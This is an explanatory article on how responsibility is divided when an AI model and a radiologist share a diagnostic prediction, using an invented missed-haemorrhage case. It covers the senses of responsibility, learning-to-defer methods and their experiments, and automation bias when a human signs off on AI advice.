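# Who is responsible for a prediction shared between a model and a human

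## Predictions, decisions and the kinds of responsibility

A prediction is a judgement about an unknown fact in a particular case. The fact need not be in the future. A radiologist who studies a head scan and concludes that the patient's brain is bleeding makes a prediction, and so does a bank's model that rates a borrower as likely to default. Machine-learning models now make many such predictions, often together with people. A doctor may check the model's result before signing a report, the model may settle some cases and pass the rest to a person, or a group may consult a model before it votes. When such a prediction is wrong and someone comes to harm, people ask who was responsible. This is hard to answer, partly because a model and a human can divide the work in several ways and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

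### A missed bleed

In an ischaemic stroke a clot blocks an artery to the brain, and in a haemorrhagic stroke a vessel bursts. The symptoms can look the same, but a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed worse, so hospitals scan the head before they give it. *Guideline Highlights*, a summary of the American stroke guideline of 2026, sets a target of 25 minutes from arrival for the first scan. The full guideline, *2026 guideline for the early management of patients with acute ischemic stroke* (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), explains that speed matters because the drug, which has a proven benefit for selected patients within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, helps less as time passes.

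Suppose a man of 68 reaches an emergency department ninety minutes after his right arm went weak and his speech slurred. He has a CT scan, which uses X-rays to image the brain in slices. An AI system analyses the images and returns "no bleed". The radiologist on call examines the same images and also reports no bleed. Relying on the radiologist's report, the stroke physician orders a clot-dissolving drug. But there is a bleed about five millimetres across, deep in the left half of the brain, and the drug enlarges it. The man survives with a permanent disability. A week later a second radiologist re-examines the scan and finds the bleed.

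The last detail matters because CT does not show every bleed. The case report *Computed tomography-negative symptomatic intracerebral hemorrhage* describes a patient whose early CT showed no bleeding, although magnetic resonance imaging did. In the invented case, the bleed was visible on the scan.

Errors of this kind are uncommon but do occur. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program from the company Aidoc with on-call residents (doctors in specialist training) at Geneva University Hospitals, taking the senior radiologist's final report as the truth. Of 761 patients scanned for a suspected ischaemic stroke, 8.9% had a bleed. The program found 94.1% of those bleeds and the residents 97.1%, so the program missed about four and the residents two. Across all 2,153 scans in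 the study there were 331 bleeds, six of which were missed by both the program and the resident. The bleeds the program missed included seven in the brain tissue that were between two and five millimetres across, much like the one in the example.

### From prediction to harm

"No bleed" is a prediction. Choosing whether to give the drug in light of that prediction is a decision, and injecting it is an action. Different people may carry out each step. In the example, the radiologist makes the prediction, the stroke physician decides whether to give the drug, and a nurse may inject it.

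A wrong prediction doesn't always change the decision. If the same man had arrived seven hours after his symptoms began, the physician might well have withheld the drug for that reason alone, and the wrong prediction would have done no harm through treatment. A physician can also make a bad decision after a correct prediction, for example by reading "bleed" in the report and ordering the drug for the wrong patient. In Geneva the program also flagged 101 scans that showed no bleed, often because of thickened membranes or calcium deposits. A physician who believed such a flag could withhold the drug from a patient who needed it.

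Writers on responsibility use these words in different ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework for working out who is responsible for what when an AI system is involved. In the journal version, Porter and colleagues (2025) call a machine's classification or prediction a "decision*", with a star to distinguish it from a decision that a person takes. They list actions, omissions and consequences separately. The star is useful because it stops readers from taking "the system decided" to mean that nobody else did, but it is plainer to say that the model predicts and a person decides.

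### The parties

The developer builds the model and sells it. The deployer, here the hospital, buys it and decides how it fits into the work. The individual users are the radiologist, who works with the model's output directly, and the stroke physician, who works with it indirectly. A committee is a group that reaches a single answer together. The person affected is the patient, who has no part in the prediction but lives with the result. Regulators are less directly involved, but they influence what the developer may sell and what the hospital may use.

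Porter and colleagues sort actors into AI systems, individual humans and institutions. Hospitals and software companies, which can owe legal duties, fit this scheme easily, but three radiologists who meet to vote on a difficult scan fit less well. Porter and colleagues leave out such groups, as well as teams of people and AI systems, although they say later versions of the framework might add them.

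### What "responsible" can mean

Most modern lists of the senses of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished four in the 1960s. The number is still unsettled, and *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) lists six. Five are needed to describe responsibility for a shared prediction.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. A party is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, whether or not it was at fault. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory that identifies causes but does not rank them. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In the example, a bleed, a report that there is none, and a physician's order for treatment based on that report are together enough for the harm. Without the report, the other two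 would not be enough, so the report is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the physician's order. The AI system's output is also a cause if it helped to produce the report, but not if the radiologist never opened it.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Tognazzini (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, describes this as perhaps the most common view among philosophers, who usually add that the person must have had some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. People can blame a radiologist who does not deserve it, so their blame does not establish that the radiologist is responsible. Most philosophers deny that present AI systems can be morally responsible. Some argue that these systems lack consciousness or understanding, while Porter and colleagues argue that they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

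Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The radiologist has to examine the scan and report on it, and the hospital has to staff the department. An AI system can have a task, such as marking suspected bleeds, but no moral or legal duty to perform it.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a much-used account from the study of public administration, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a superior or a professional association. The actor must give an account, and the forum can ask questions and then pass judgement. That judgement must be able to have consequences, though they may be as informal as a damaged reputation. Publishing information is therefore not enough, since nobody in particular has to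 examine it. Philosophers sometimes use "accountability" to mean deserving resentment or punishment. It is less confusing to call that blame, because a radiologist who explains a missed bleed to a hospital inquiry has met a duty of accountability even if the inquiry concludes that nobody did anything wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Porter and colleagues also use the term to cover criminal punishment. People and institutions can be liable, but an AI system cannot, because no legal system treats it as a legal person.

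Someone can be responsible for an accident in one sense but not in another. Tognazzini imagines a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. If another guest had shoved him into it, he would be causally responsible for the broken vase but not morally responsible, since he could not help it. If a waiter had knocked it over through carelessness, the waiter would be to blame, but the catering company might have to pay, because the law often makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The company can be liable even if its managers chose and trained the waiter carefully.

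As a rule, then, a party must have contributed to a harm to be blamed or held liable for it, but contributing is not enough for either. People easily forget that it is not enough. In 2022 NHS England advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. Their view is reasonable, because an investigator who cannot speak of causes will find it hard to say what to change.

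### The last error and the next one

Blame, liability and, for the most part, accountability concern something that has already happened. Role responsibility can also include what someone must do to prevent the same thing from happening again.

The developer may be the only one able to retrain the AI system to detect very small bleeds, and it can do so whether or not it was at fault for missing this one. The hospital could decide that a second radiologist should read every stroke scan without first settling whether the first radiologist was careless. A court, in turn, may award compensation without changing how the department works. Liability also requires harm. If the physician had withheld the drug for some other reason, the patient could claim nothing for the effects of a treatment he never had, but the hospital would have just as much reason to find out how the bleed was missed.

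Porter and colleagues ask that any duty assigned for the future be clearly stated, suited to the setting, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, an instruction that the radiologist must recheck every negative result from the AI system is clear enough, but the radiologist may not be able to follow it if too many scans arrive in a night.

### Five ways to divide the work

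A hospital can handle the head scan in at least five ways. They differ in who produces the final prediction, which is the one the stroke physician has when deciding about the drug.

| Arrangement | What happens to the scan | Who produces the final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The AI system analyses it and the result goes straight to the stroke physician | The model |
| Human alone | The radiologist examines it without any AI output | The radiologist |
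| Model with deferral | The system either keeps the scan or hands it to the radiologist | The model for scans it keeps, the radiologist for the others |
| Model as adviser | The radiologist sees the AI output, examines the scan and signs the report | The radiologist |
| Committee | Several readers, with or without a model, combine their judgements by an agreed rule | The committee |

Vendors do not normally sell these programs for use on their own. The one in Geneva is sold as a triage and notification tool that flags suspected bleeds so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. Researchers still test such programs alone, and the results vary a good deal. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. Aidoc's program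 found 90.3% of the bleeds, compared with 84% in Geneva. The other two, whose makers asked not to be named, found 63.6% and 61.4%.

Radiologists working without AI in Stockholm found 86.4% of the bleeds on the first reading, which a resident usually did. The hospital practises double reading, in which a second radiologist interprets the same scan, and the second readers found 95.5%. All these figures may be slightly too high, since the researchers did not re-examine scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative. The second reading came up to a few days later, which was soon enough to correct the record but far too late for a drug that a patient needs within hours. The treatment decision therefore depended on the first reader's prediction.

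Under deferral, a component called the rejector decides whether the model or the human predicts for each scan, but makes no prediction about the bleed itself. A simple rejector compares the model's confidence with a threshold. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, used 2,960 scans from Würzburg to examine whether an AI confidence score could serve as a threshold in clinical use. If the model's confidence on the 68-year-old man's scan met the threshold, "no bleed" was the model's prediction and the radiologist never saw the images. With a stricter threshold, the scan would have gone to the radiologist, whose prediction would have been final.

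When the model only advises, the radiologist who signs the report makes the final prediction, even if the report repeats the AI output word for word. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that a first reader combined with Aidoc's program would have found 96.0% of the bleeds, but no radiologist in the study worked that way. The calculation assumes a reader who accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how radiologists would perform with the program.

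A committee needs a rule for turning several opinions into one. To establish the truth about 385 positive or disputed scans, the Stockholm researchers had one radiologist review the images and a neuroradiologist, a specialist in the brain, settle any remaining doubts. This is a chain rather than a committee, because the final prediction comes from whoever decides last. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that a stroke team include clinicians, nurses, and laboratory and radiology staff, but these people do different jobs and one person may still make the prediction about the bleed, so the team is not necessarily a committee. If three radiologists examine the man's scan and vote two to one that there is no bleed, the final prediction is the committee's, even though one member thinks it is wrong.

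## Choosing case by case whether the model or the human predicts

The rejector has to choose between the model and the radiologist before anyone knows whether there is a bleed, so it must rely on how often each of them is wrong about similar scans. Computer scientists have a precise rule for choosing well. Somebody has to decide how much weight the rule gives each kind of error, and the rule also depends on human error rates, which may change once the system is in use.

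### A model that abstains when unsure

The earliest rule takes no account of the human. C.K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals more generally. His rule lets the model decline to answer, which is called a reject option. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe the usual modern form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.10, it answers when it is at least 90% sure.

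Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 head scans of three kinds and knows how often the model and the radiologist are wrong about each kind. The figures are invented.

| Kind of scan | Number | Model's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 1% | 3% | 7 | 21 |
| Subtle | 200 | 20% | 10% | 40 | 20 |
| Postoperative | 100 | 30% | 40% | 30 | 40 |
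| All | 1,000 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 77 | 81 |

The model alone makes 77 errors and the radiologist alone makes 81. If the model defers whenever its own error rate exceeds 10%, it handles the clear scans and the radiologist reads the other 300. The expected total is then 7 + 20 + 40 = 67 errors, fewer than either makes alone.

No other threshold gives a total below 67. With a threshold of 25%, the model would hand over only the postoperative scans, and the total would rise to 87, which is worse than with no deferral. The model's uncertainty about those scans is justified, but the radiologist is even less accurate on them.

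### Learning when the human would do worse

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed that the system should also learn where the human goes wrong, which they called learning to defer. One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind that lacks pigment. A model with a reject option would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

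They also proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. If the human's expected loss is the same on every case, it acts as a fixed penalty for deferring, and the two methods have the same objective. The methods differ only when the human is better at some cases than at others, as the radiologist is here. The best rule leaves the postoperative scans with the model and defers only the subtle scans, for a total of 7 + 20 + 30 = 57 errors.

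Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write the general problem with three functions. The classifier m makes a prediction m(X) from the scan X. The human makes a prediction h(Z) from information Z, which may include things the model lacks, such as the patient's notes. The rejector r gives r(X) = 0 if the model is to predict and r(X) = 1 if the human is. If Y is the truth, the system error is

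system error = P(r(X) = 0 and m(X) ≠ Y) + P(r(X) = 1 and h(Z) ≠ Y).

Under the best rule in the example, this is 3.7% from the model plus 2.0% from the radiologist, or 5.7%. The full version adds an optional penalty for each party:

L(m, r) = E{ (1 − r(X)) · (I(m(X) ≠ Y) + c_AI) + r(X) · (I(h(Z) ≠ Y) + c_HUM) }.

Here I(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The penalties c_AI and c_HUM can vary with the case and the answer. When both are zero, L is the system error. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best rejector in that case defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right, given the model's input.

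A hospital may also limit how many scans the radiologist receives. Mozannar and colleagues write this limit as P(r(X) = 1) ≤ β. If β is 0.10, the system may defer 100 of the 1,000 scans, and it should choose those for which the radiologist improves most on the model. Deferring 100 of the subtle scans gives 67 errors. The 10% threshold gives the same number of errors but requires three times as much work from the radiologist. A system that ranked scans only by its own uncertainty would defer the 100 postoperative scans, which gives 87 errors.

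### The price of preferring a human answer

A hospital might want a person to make a prediction even where the model is somewhat more accurate, because an inquiry can question a radiologist, but not a model, about a reading. The hospital can express this preference through the penalties. For example, it can count a model error as 1.5 times as bad as a radiologist's by setting c_AI to 0.5 whenever the model is wrong and to zero otherwise.

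The model's weighted error rate is then 1.5% on clear scans, 30% on subtle ones and 45% on postoperative ones. The model still reads the clear scans, since the radiologist's error rate on them is 3%, but the postoperative scans move to the radiologist, whose error rate on them is 40%. This preference raises the expected number of errors per thousand scans from 57 to 67, but reduces errors on scans that no radiologist has looked at from 37 to 7.

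The new rule is an improvement by the hospital's own measure, because the weighted total falls from 75.5 to 70.5. The ten extra errors appear only in an unweighted count. Any weight between about 1.33 and 3 gives the same allocation. Above 3, every scan goes to the radiologist, which brings the total back to 81.

The form of the penalty matters more, because two penalties that both favour the human can send the radiologist different patients. Suppose the hospital instead adds a penalty of 0.05 to every prediction the model makes, right or wrong. The clear scans then go to the radiologist, because the model's 1% error rate plus the 5% penalty is more than the radiologist's 3% error rate. The postoperative scans stay with the model. The radiologist reads 900 scans, and the radiologist and the model together make 71 errors.

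### Why the rule is hard to learn

The example gives the error rates and the kinds of scan, but a real system has to learn both from past cases, and it needs the truth and the human's prediction for each case. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the truth and the prediction of a radiologist outside that group as the human's. This is expensive, although hospitals that have two radiologists read each scan already collect similar data.

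The simplest method is to train the model for overall accuracy, estimate separately how likely the human is to be wrong, and defer to the human when they look more reliable. But a model trained this way cannot adapt to the human. For example, a simple model that tries to fit every scan may do badly on all of them, when it could have become good at the scans the radiologist misreads. To specialize like this, the system has to learn the model and the rejector together, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

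Mozannar and colleagues showed how difficult this can be, even for linear models. A linear model adds up weighted features of the scan and answers "bleed" if the total is high enough. This divides the possible scans with one flat boundary. Without deferral, if a boundary perfectly separates the bleeds from the other scans, linear programming, a standard method, can find one quickly. With a linear rejector added, no efficient method can guarantee an error rate even slightly below one half, even when some pair of model and rejector would make no errors. The result holds unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

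The proof turns an older problem into a deferral problem. In the older problem, put in terms of scans, the right answer is "bleed" only for scans on the positive side of two flat boundaries at once. Earlier work had shown that finding two such boundaries from examples is hard, even if the goal is only to do slightly better than guessing. The deferral problem adds a human who always answers "no bleed". The rejector can use one boundary and defer every scan on its negative side, where the human is correct. The model can use the other boundary for the remaining scans. This pair makes no errors, so a fast method for finding good pairs would also solve the older problem. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that hospital data are this difficult.

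For smaller datasets, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method. It uses two yes-or-no variables for each past case i: t_i is 1 if the model is wrong, and r_i is 1 if the system defers. The model's error should count only when the system keeps the case, which suggests multiplying t_i by (1 − r_i), but products of variables make such problems much harder to solve. They replace the product with a quantity φ_i that must be at least t_i − r_i and at least 0. The program then minimises

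Σ ( φ_i + r_i · I(h_i ≠ y_i) ),

where h_i is the human's prediction and y_i the truth. If the model is wrong and the system defers, φ_i can be 0. If the model is wrong and the system keeps the case, φ_i must be 1. Further constraints tie the variables to the weights of the linear model and rejector, and a limit on deferral takes one extra line. The result, known as a mixed-integer linear program, finds the fewest possible errors on the training data, but it becomes slow as the data grow and can fit accidents of a small sample.

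Larger systems need a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count that ordinary training methods can reduce step by step. The system divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and the option of deferring. Call the share on the correct answer p(y) and the share on deferral p(defer). The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020 is

−log p(y) − I(h = y) · log p(defer),

and the one from 2023 is

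−2 log( p(y) + I(h = y) · p(defer) ).

When the human is wrong, the 2020 and 2023 versions both push the model towards the correct answer. When the human is right, the 2020 version still penalises the model for a wrong answer, even if the system defers. The 2023 version accepts either a correct answer or a deferral, so the model doesn't have to learn the cases that the human handles well.

Minimising the 2020 loss over all possible functions yields the best rule, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a system restricted to linear functions. Minimising the 2023 loss finds a perfect pair if the chosen type of model contains one. However, that loss is harder to minimise, and training can settle on a solution that is not the best.

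### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had no suitable human decisions, so they simulated each human with a second model that received extra information. In one test, they made the simulated human unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions about younger defendants or about male patients. At every rate of deferral, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than one with only a reject option. The best versions beat both the model and the simulated human, and deferred less often on the group for which the simulated human was unreliable.

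In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with simulated people who recognised only some of the kinds. With 2,000 training images, their method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the human's reliability separately. The gap was smaller when they based the human on labels from real annotators, with 96.3% for their method and 95.1% for the other.

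Their test on abusive tweets is more relevant to responsibility. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated human who was equally accurate on both groups. When they combined the two by comparing separate reliability estimates, the difference rose to 0.449, and their own method did not reduce it significantly. Dividing the work made the system less fair than either the model or the human alone, so examining each separately would not have revealed the problem.

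The 2023 experiments were the broadest. On artificial data built so that the best possible error rate was about 7.5%, the integer program had an error rate of 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On data with real human labels, the advantage largely disappeared. Across nine such tasks, the new surrogate was the most accurate on three, and a plain threshold on the model's confidence, essentially Chow's rule, was the most accurate on four. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the surrogate scored 97.6% and several older methods 97.8%. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the comparison of separate reliability estimates first. Learning to defer can prevent many errors, as with the 1,000 scans, but only if the human's strengths differ from the model's in ways the system can detect.

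### Scarce labels, tired readers and full queues

All these methods assume that human predictions are plentiful and that the human's accuracy stays the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why organisations rarely have enough human predictions. Its example is a fraud team that reviews only the hardest 5% or so of purchases, so its records contain no human predictions for the rest, and the reviewed cases are not a random sample. A hospital that introduced deferral would have the same problem when it retrained the system, because radiologists would no longer have read the clear scans.

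Several groups have tried to use fewer labels. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that consults only some of the experts about each training case. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use a small set of an expert's past answers to predict where that expert will be right, and then generate the missing labels. With 100 labels per expert, their system classified about 89% of the ten-kind photographs correctly, against 76.3% for the model alone. The experts were simulated and always identified eight of the ten kinds correctly. With experts who could reliably identify only two kinds, every version of the system did worse than the model alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points.

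Human accuracy also varies over a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% later the same morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers to the expert less when accuracy drops. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard measure of discrimination, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836. A hospital would probably see a smaller gain, because the researchers simulated the radiologist and enlarged the decline in accuracy to make differences between the methods easier to see. When they replayed the real answers of three image annotators, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

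In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) treat fatigue as a result of deferral. Their simulated human improves during a short warm-up and then declines as deferred cases accumulate, while cases the model handles cause no fatigue. The system therefore has to account for the chance that deferring a case now will make the human less reliable later. It must also keep the human's workload between a lower and an upper limit, so it cannot gradually stop consulting the human. In tests with simulated people, it was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four image datasets.

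*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue: a language model answers questions and can send them to experts who may already have others waiting. The system defers when the model's probability of being right is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. The paper sets penalties of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review. With experts who respond at once, the system then defers any answer less than 75% likely to be right. It defers nothing when the queue is full. In a hospital run this way, whether a radiologist saw the 68-year-old man's scan could depend on how many other patients had arrived that hour.

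### Who set the costs

None of this work explains where the penalties in the formula should come from. Saketos and colleagues treat them as known, and most of the experiments just count errors. Counting errors is also a choice, because it treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, although they harm a stroke patient in different ways. The penalties can reflect that difference, but somebody has to decide how large it is.

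The developer would usually fix the loss during training, and the hospital might adjust the threshold or the limit on deferrals. Either choice can move a whole class of patients from one reader to another, as the weight of 1.5 did with the postoperative scans. The radiologist on call makes neither choice. Anyone investigating why nobody examined a certain kind of scan will have to question the people who made these choices, and they can answer properly only if they recorded their reasons and the number of errors they expected.

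### A scan that should have been deferred

Suppose the rejector had treated the 68-year-old man's scan as clear and left it to the model, which missed the bleed. Saying afterwards that the system should have deferred the scan can mean different things.

It may mean only that a radiologist would have found the bleed, which does not show that the rule was wrong. The model is expected to make seven errors on the 700 clear scans, and if the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the model's, the radiologist would have avoided nearly all seven. But sending all 700 to the radiologist would have produced 21 errors. A good rule will sometimes leave the model a scan that the human would have read correctly, because nothing in the rejector's input distinguishes that scan from the others.

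The rejector may instead have misjudged the scan. Perhaps the model is wrong on 20% of very small, deep bleeds, and the developer had never measured its performance on them. The developer could have found this fault in the system by testing. Or the estimates may have been accurate, but the hospital may have capped deferrals because it had too few radiologists at night. In that case staffing explains the error, and the hospital has to give that explanation. The radiologist never read the scan in either case, so they did not cause the error and cannot explain it.

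A hospital can tell these possibilities apart only if it knows how often the model is wrong on the scans the model keeps, and deferral tends to hide this. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the correct answer becomes known only for cases that go to an expert. High confidence is a poor substitute for that answer. On a set of medical exam questions, one of their language models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed. The hospital could send a random sample of the kept scans to a radiologist. This would use up some of the time that deferral was meant to save, but without it the hospital couldn't tell whether the rejector was working.

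Mou and colleagues also warn that when their system rates an expert as less reliable, it assigns more cases to the model. This reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is the one making mistakes. They recommend that experts remain able to override the system, but a radiologist can do so only for scans he or she knows about.

### Readers left with the hard scans

The best rule in the example gives the radiologist only 200 subtle scans. The calculation assumes that the error rate will stay at 10%, but that rate comes from a time when subtle scans were mixed with four times as many others. It could change if hard scans tire readers faster, or if readers approach a scan differently when they know the model has left it to them.

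Most of the experiments could not test this. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that the evaluation of one earlier deferral system used old labels from people who did not know they were part of a team with an AI. In both simulations of fatigue, the human's accuracy depends on the time or the workload but not on the difficulty of the image, so the simulations cannot show what happens when the human no longer sees the easy images.

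*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested whether clinicians behave as usual when an AI system withholds some of its predictions about a patient. Abstaining partly reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But clinicians also missed more conditions than they did without any AI, and so undertreated patients, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction was not evidence either way. This harm appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI, so training may help. The clinicians could still see the system's other predictions, whereas a radiologist who receives a deferred head scan may see no AI output at all, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

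If the radiologist's error rate on subtle scans rose from 10% to just 15%, the best rule would produce 67 errors instead of 57, no better than the total predicted for the simple threshold. At 20%, it would produce 77, the same as the model working alone. Trials in cancer screening have begun to measure readers' performance under this kind of allocation, but a hospital that relies on error rates measured before deferral began cannot know which of these totals applies to it.

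## What changes when the model advises and a human signs

When the model advises, the radiologist signs every report, so the final prediction is formally the radiologist's. But the model can strongly influence that prediction, and the signed report doesn't show how much it did.

### From the output to the signature

The AI output "no bleed" on the 68-year-old man's scan can have an effect before the radiologist sees any image. If the program is a triage tool like the one in Geneva, a scan without a flag may wait behind the others. When the radiologist opens it, the missing flag is already a reason to expect to find little.

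It also matters whether the radiologist sees the images or the AI output first. A radiologist who examines the images first can compare their own opinion with the output and will notice if the two differ. If they see "no bleed" first, they may look for confirmation instead. The software could hide the output until the radiologist has entered a finding, but that adds a step while a stroke patient is waiting for treatment.

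Suppose the radiologist notices a faint bright spot deep in the left half of the brain. Signing a report that agrees with the AI output takes a moment. Disagreeing means looking again, perhaps calling a colleague and, if the hospital requires it, writing down a reason for the override. A hospital might adopt this rule to discourage careless overrides, but if it requires no reason for agreeing, the rule also encourages careless agreement on a busy night.

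In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the model, working separately, would give the same wrong answer on about 16 scans and different answers on about 126, assuming their errors are unrelated within each kind of scan. The radiologist would be right on about 61 of those 126 and the model on about 65. If the radiologist keeps every answer on which the two agree, overall accuracy depends on how the radiologist settles the 126 disagreements.

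| How the radiologist settles the disagreements | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original answer | 81 |
| Always adopts the model's answer | 77 |
| Picks the right answer half the time | 79 |
| Picks the right answer two thirds of the time | 58 |
| Always picks the right answer | 16 |

The best deferral rule produced 57 errors and gave the radiologist only 200 of the 1,000 scans. A radiologist who reads all 1,000 with the model's advice has to resolve slightly more than two thirds of the disagreements correctly to make fewer errors.

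A radiologist who always adopts the model's answer adds nothing to its accuracy, even though they sign every report. The hospital could detect this by counting overrides, but only if it knows how often the radiologist and the model disagree when they work separately. On clear scans, they would agree 96% of the time even if the radiologist never saw the model's answer, so frequent agreement proves little by itself. But if their separate readings would differ on 126 of 1,000 scans and the radiologist overrode the model on only five, that would suggest the radiologist was mostly following the model.

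### Where advice helps and where it hurts

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

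People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). If a radiologist has to sign every report, the fair comparison is with an unaided radiologist, and advice usually helps. If the hospital could let the model report alone, it also has to ask whether the radiologist's final say makes the predictions worse.

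When the humans were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Perhaps people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves, so they settle more of the disagreements correctly.

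A hospital may not know which of these situations it is in. The residents in Geneva found a larger share of the bleeds than the program did, but in Stockholm Aidoc's program found more than the first readers. The pooled experiments end in mid-2023 and models have improved a great deal since, so more hospitals may now be in the situation where the human's final say lowers accuracy. The average is also a poor guide to any single workplace, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Most of the experiments took place outside medicine, and some tested students or online workers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference.

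An average can also hide harm to particular patients. Suppose the radiologist defers to the model in half of their disagreements, regardless of which is right. In the example, errors fall from 21 to 14 on the clear scans and from 40 to 35 on the postoperative scans, because the model is more accurate on both. But errors rise from 20 to 30 on the subtle scans. The total falls only from 81 to 79, but the advice has shifted errors onto patients like the man with the five-millimetre bleed.

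Automation bias produces this kind of harm, and the 2025 experiment on selective prediction showed that it affects clinicians too. Vaccaro and colleagues describe people who accept an AI's suggestion without looking for further information, and others who make the opposite mistake and ignore good suggestions because they distrust machines.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

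Even a fully attentive person may show automation bias, following advice too often, if a mistake made against the advice is worse for them than the same mistake made in line with it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out what follows from this assumption.

Their model has a safe action and a risky one. For the radiologist, reporting "no bleed" is risky, because it opens the way to the drug, and reporting a possible bleed is safe. Let c_I be the cost of a false alarm and c_II the cost of a missed bleed. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the radiologist should report "no bleed" only when the probability of a bleed is at most

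c_I / (c_I + c_II).

If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a bleed is a probability of 10%. The radiologist compares that threshold with their own estimate, made after weighing the images and the AI output, so the advice has already had its proper influence as evidence.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for being wrong against the recommendation. Call it Δ_I for a false alarm after the system has returned "no bleed", and Δ_II for a missed bleed after it has returned "bleed". The threshold now depends on the output:

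- after "no bleed": (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)
- after "bleed": c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

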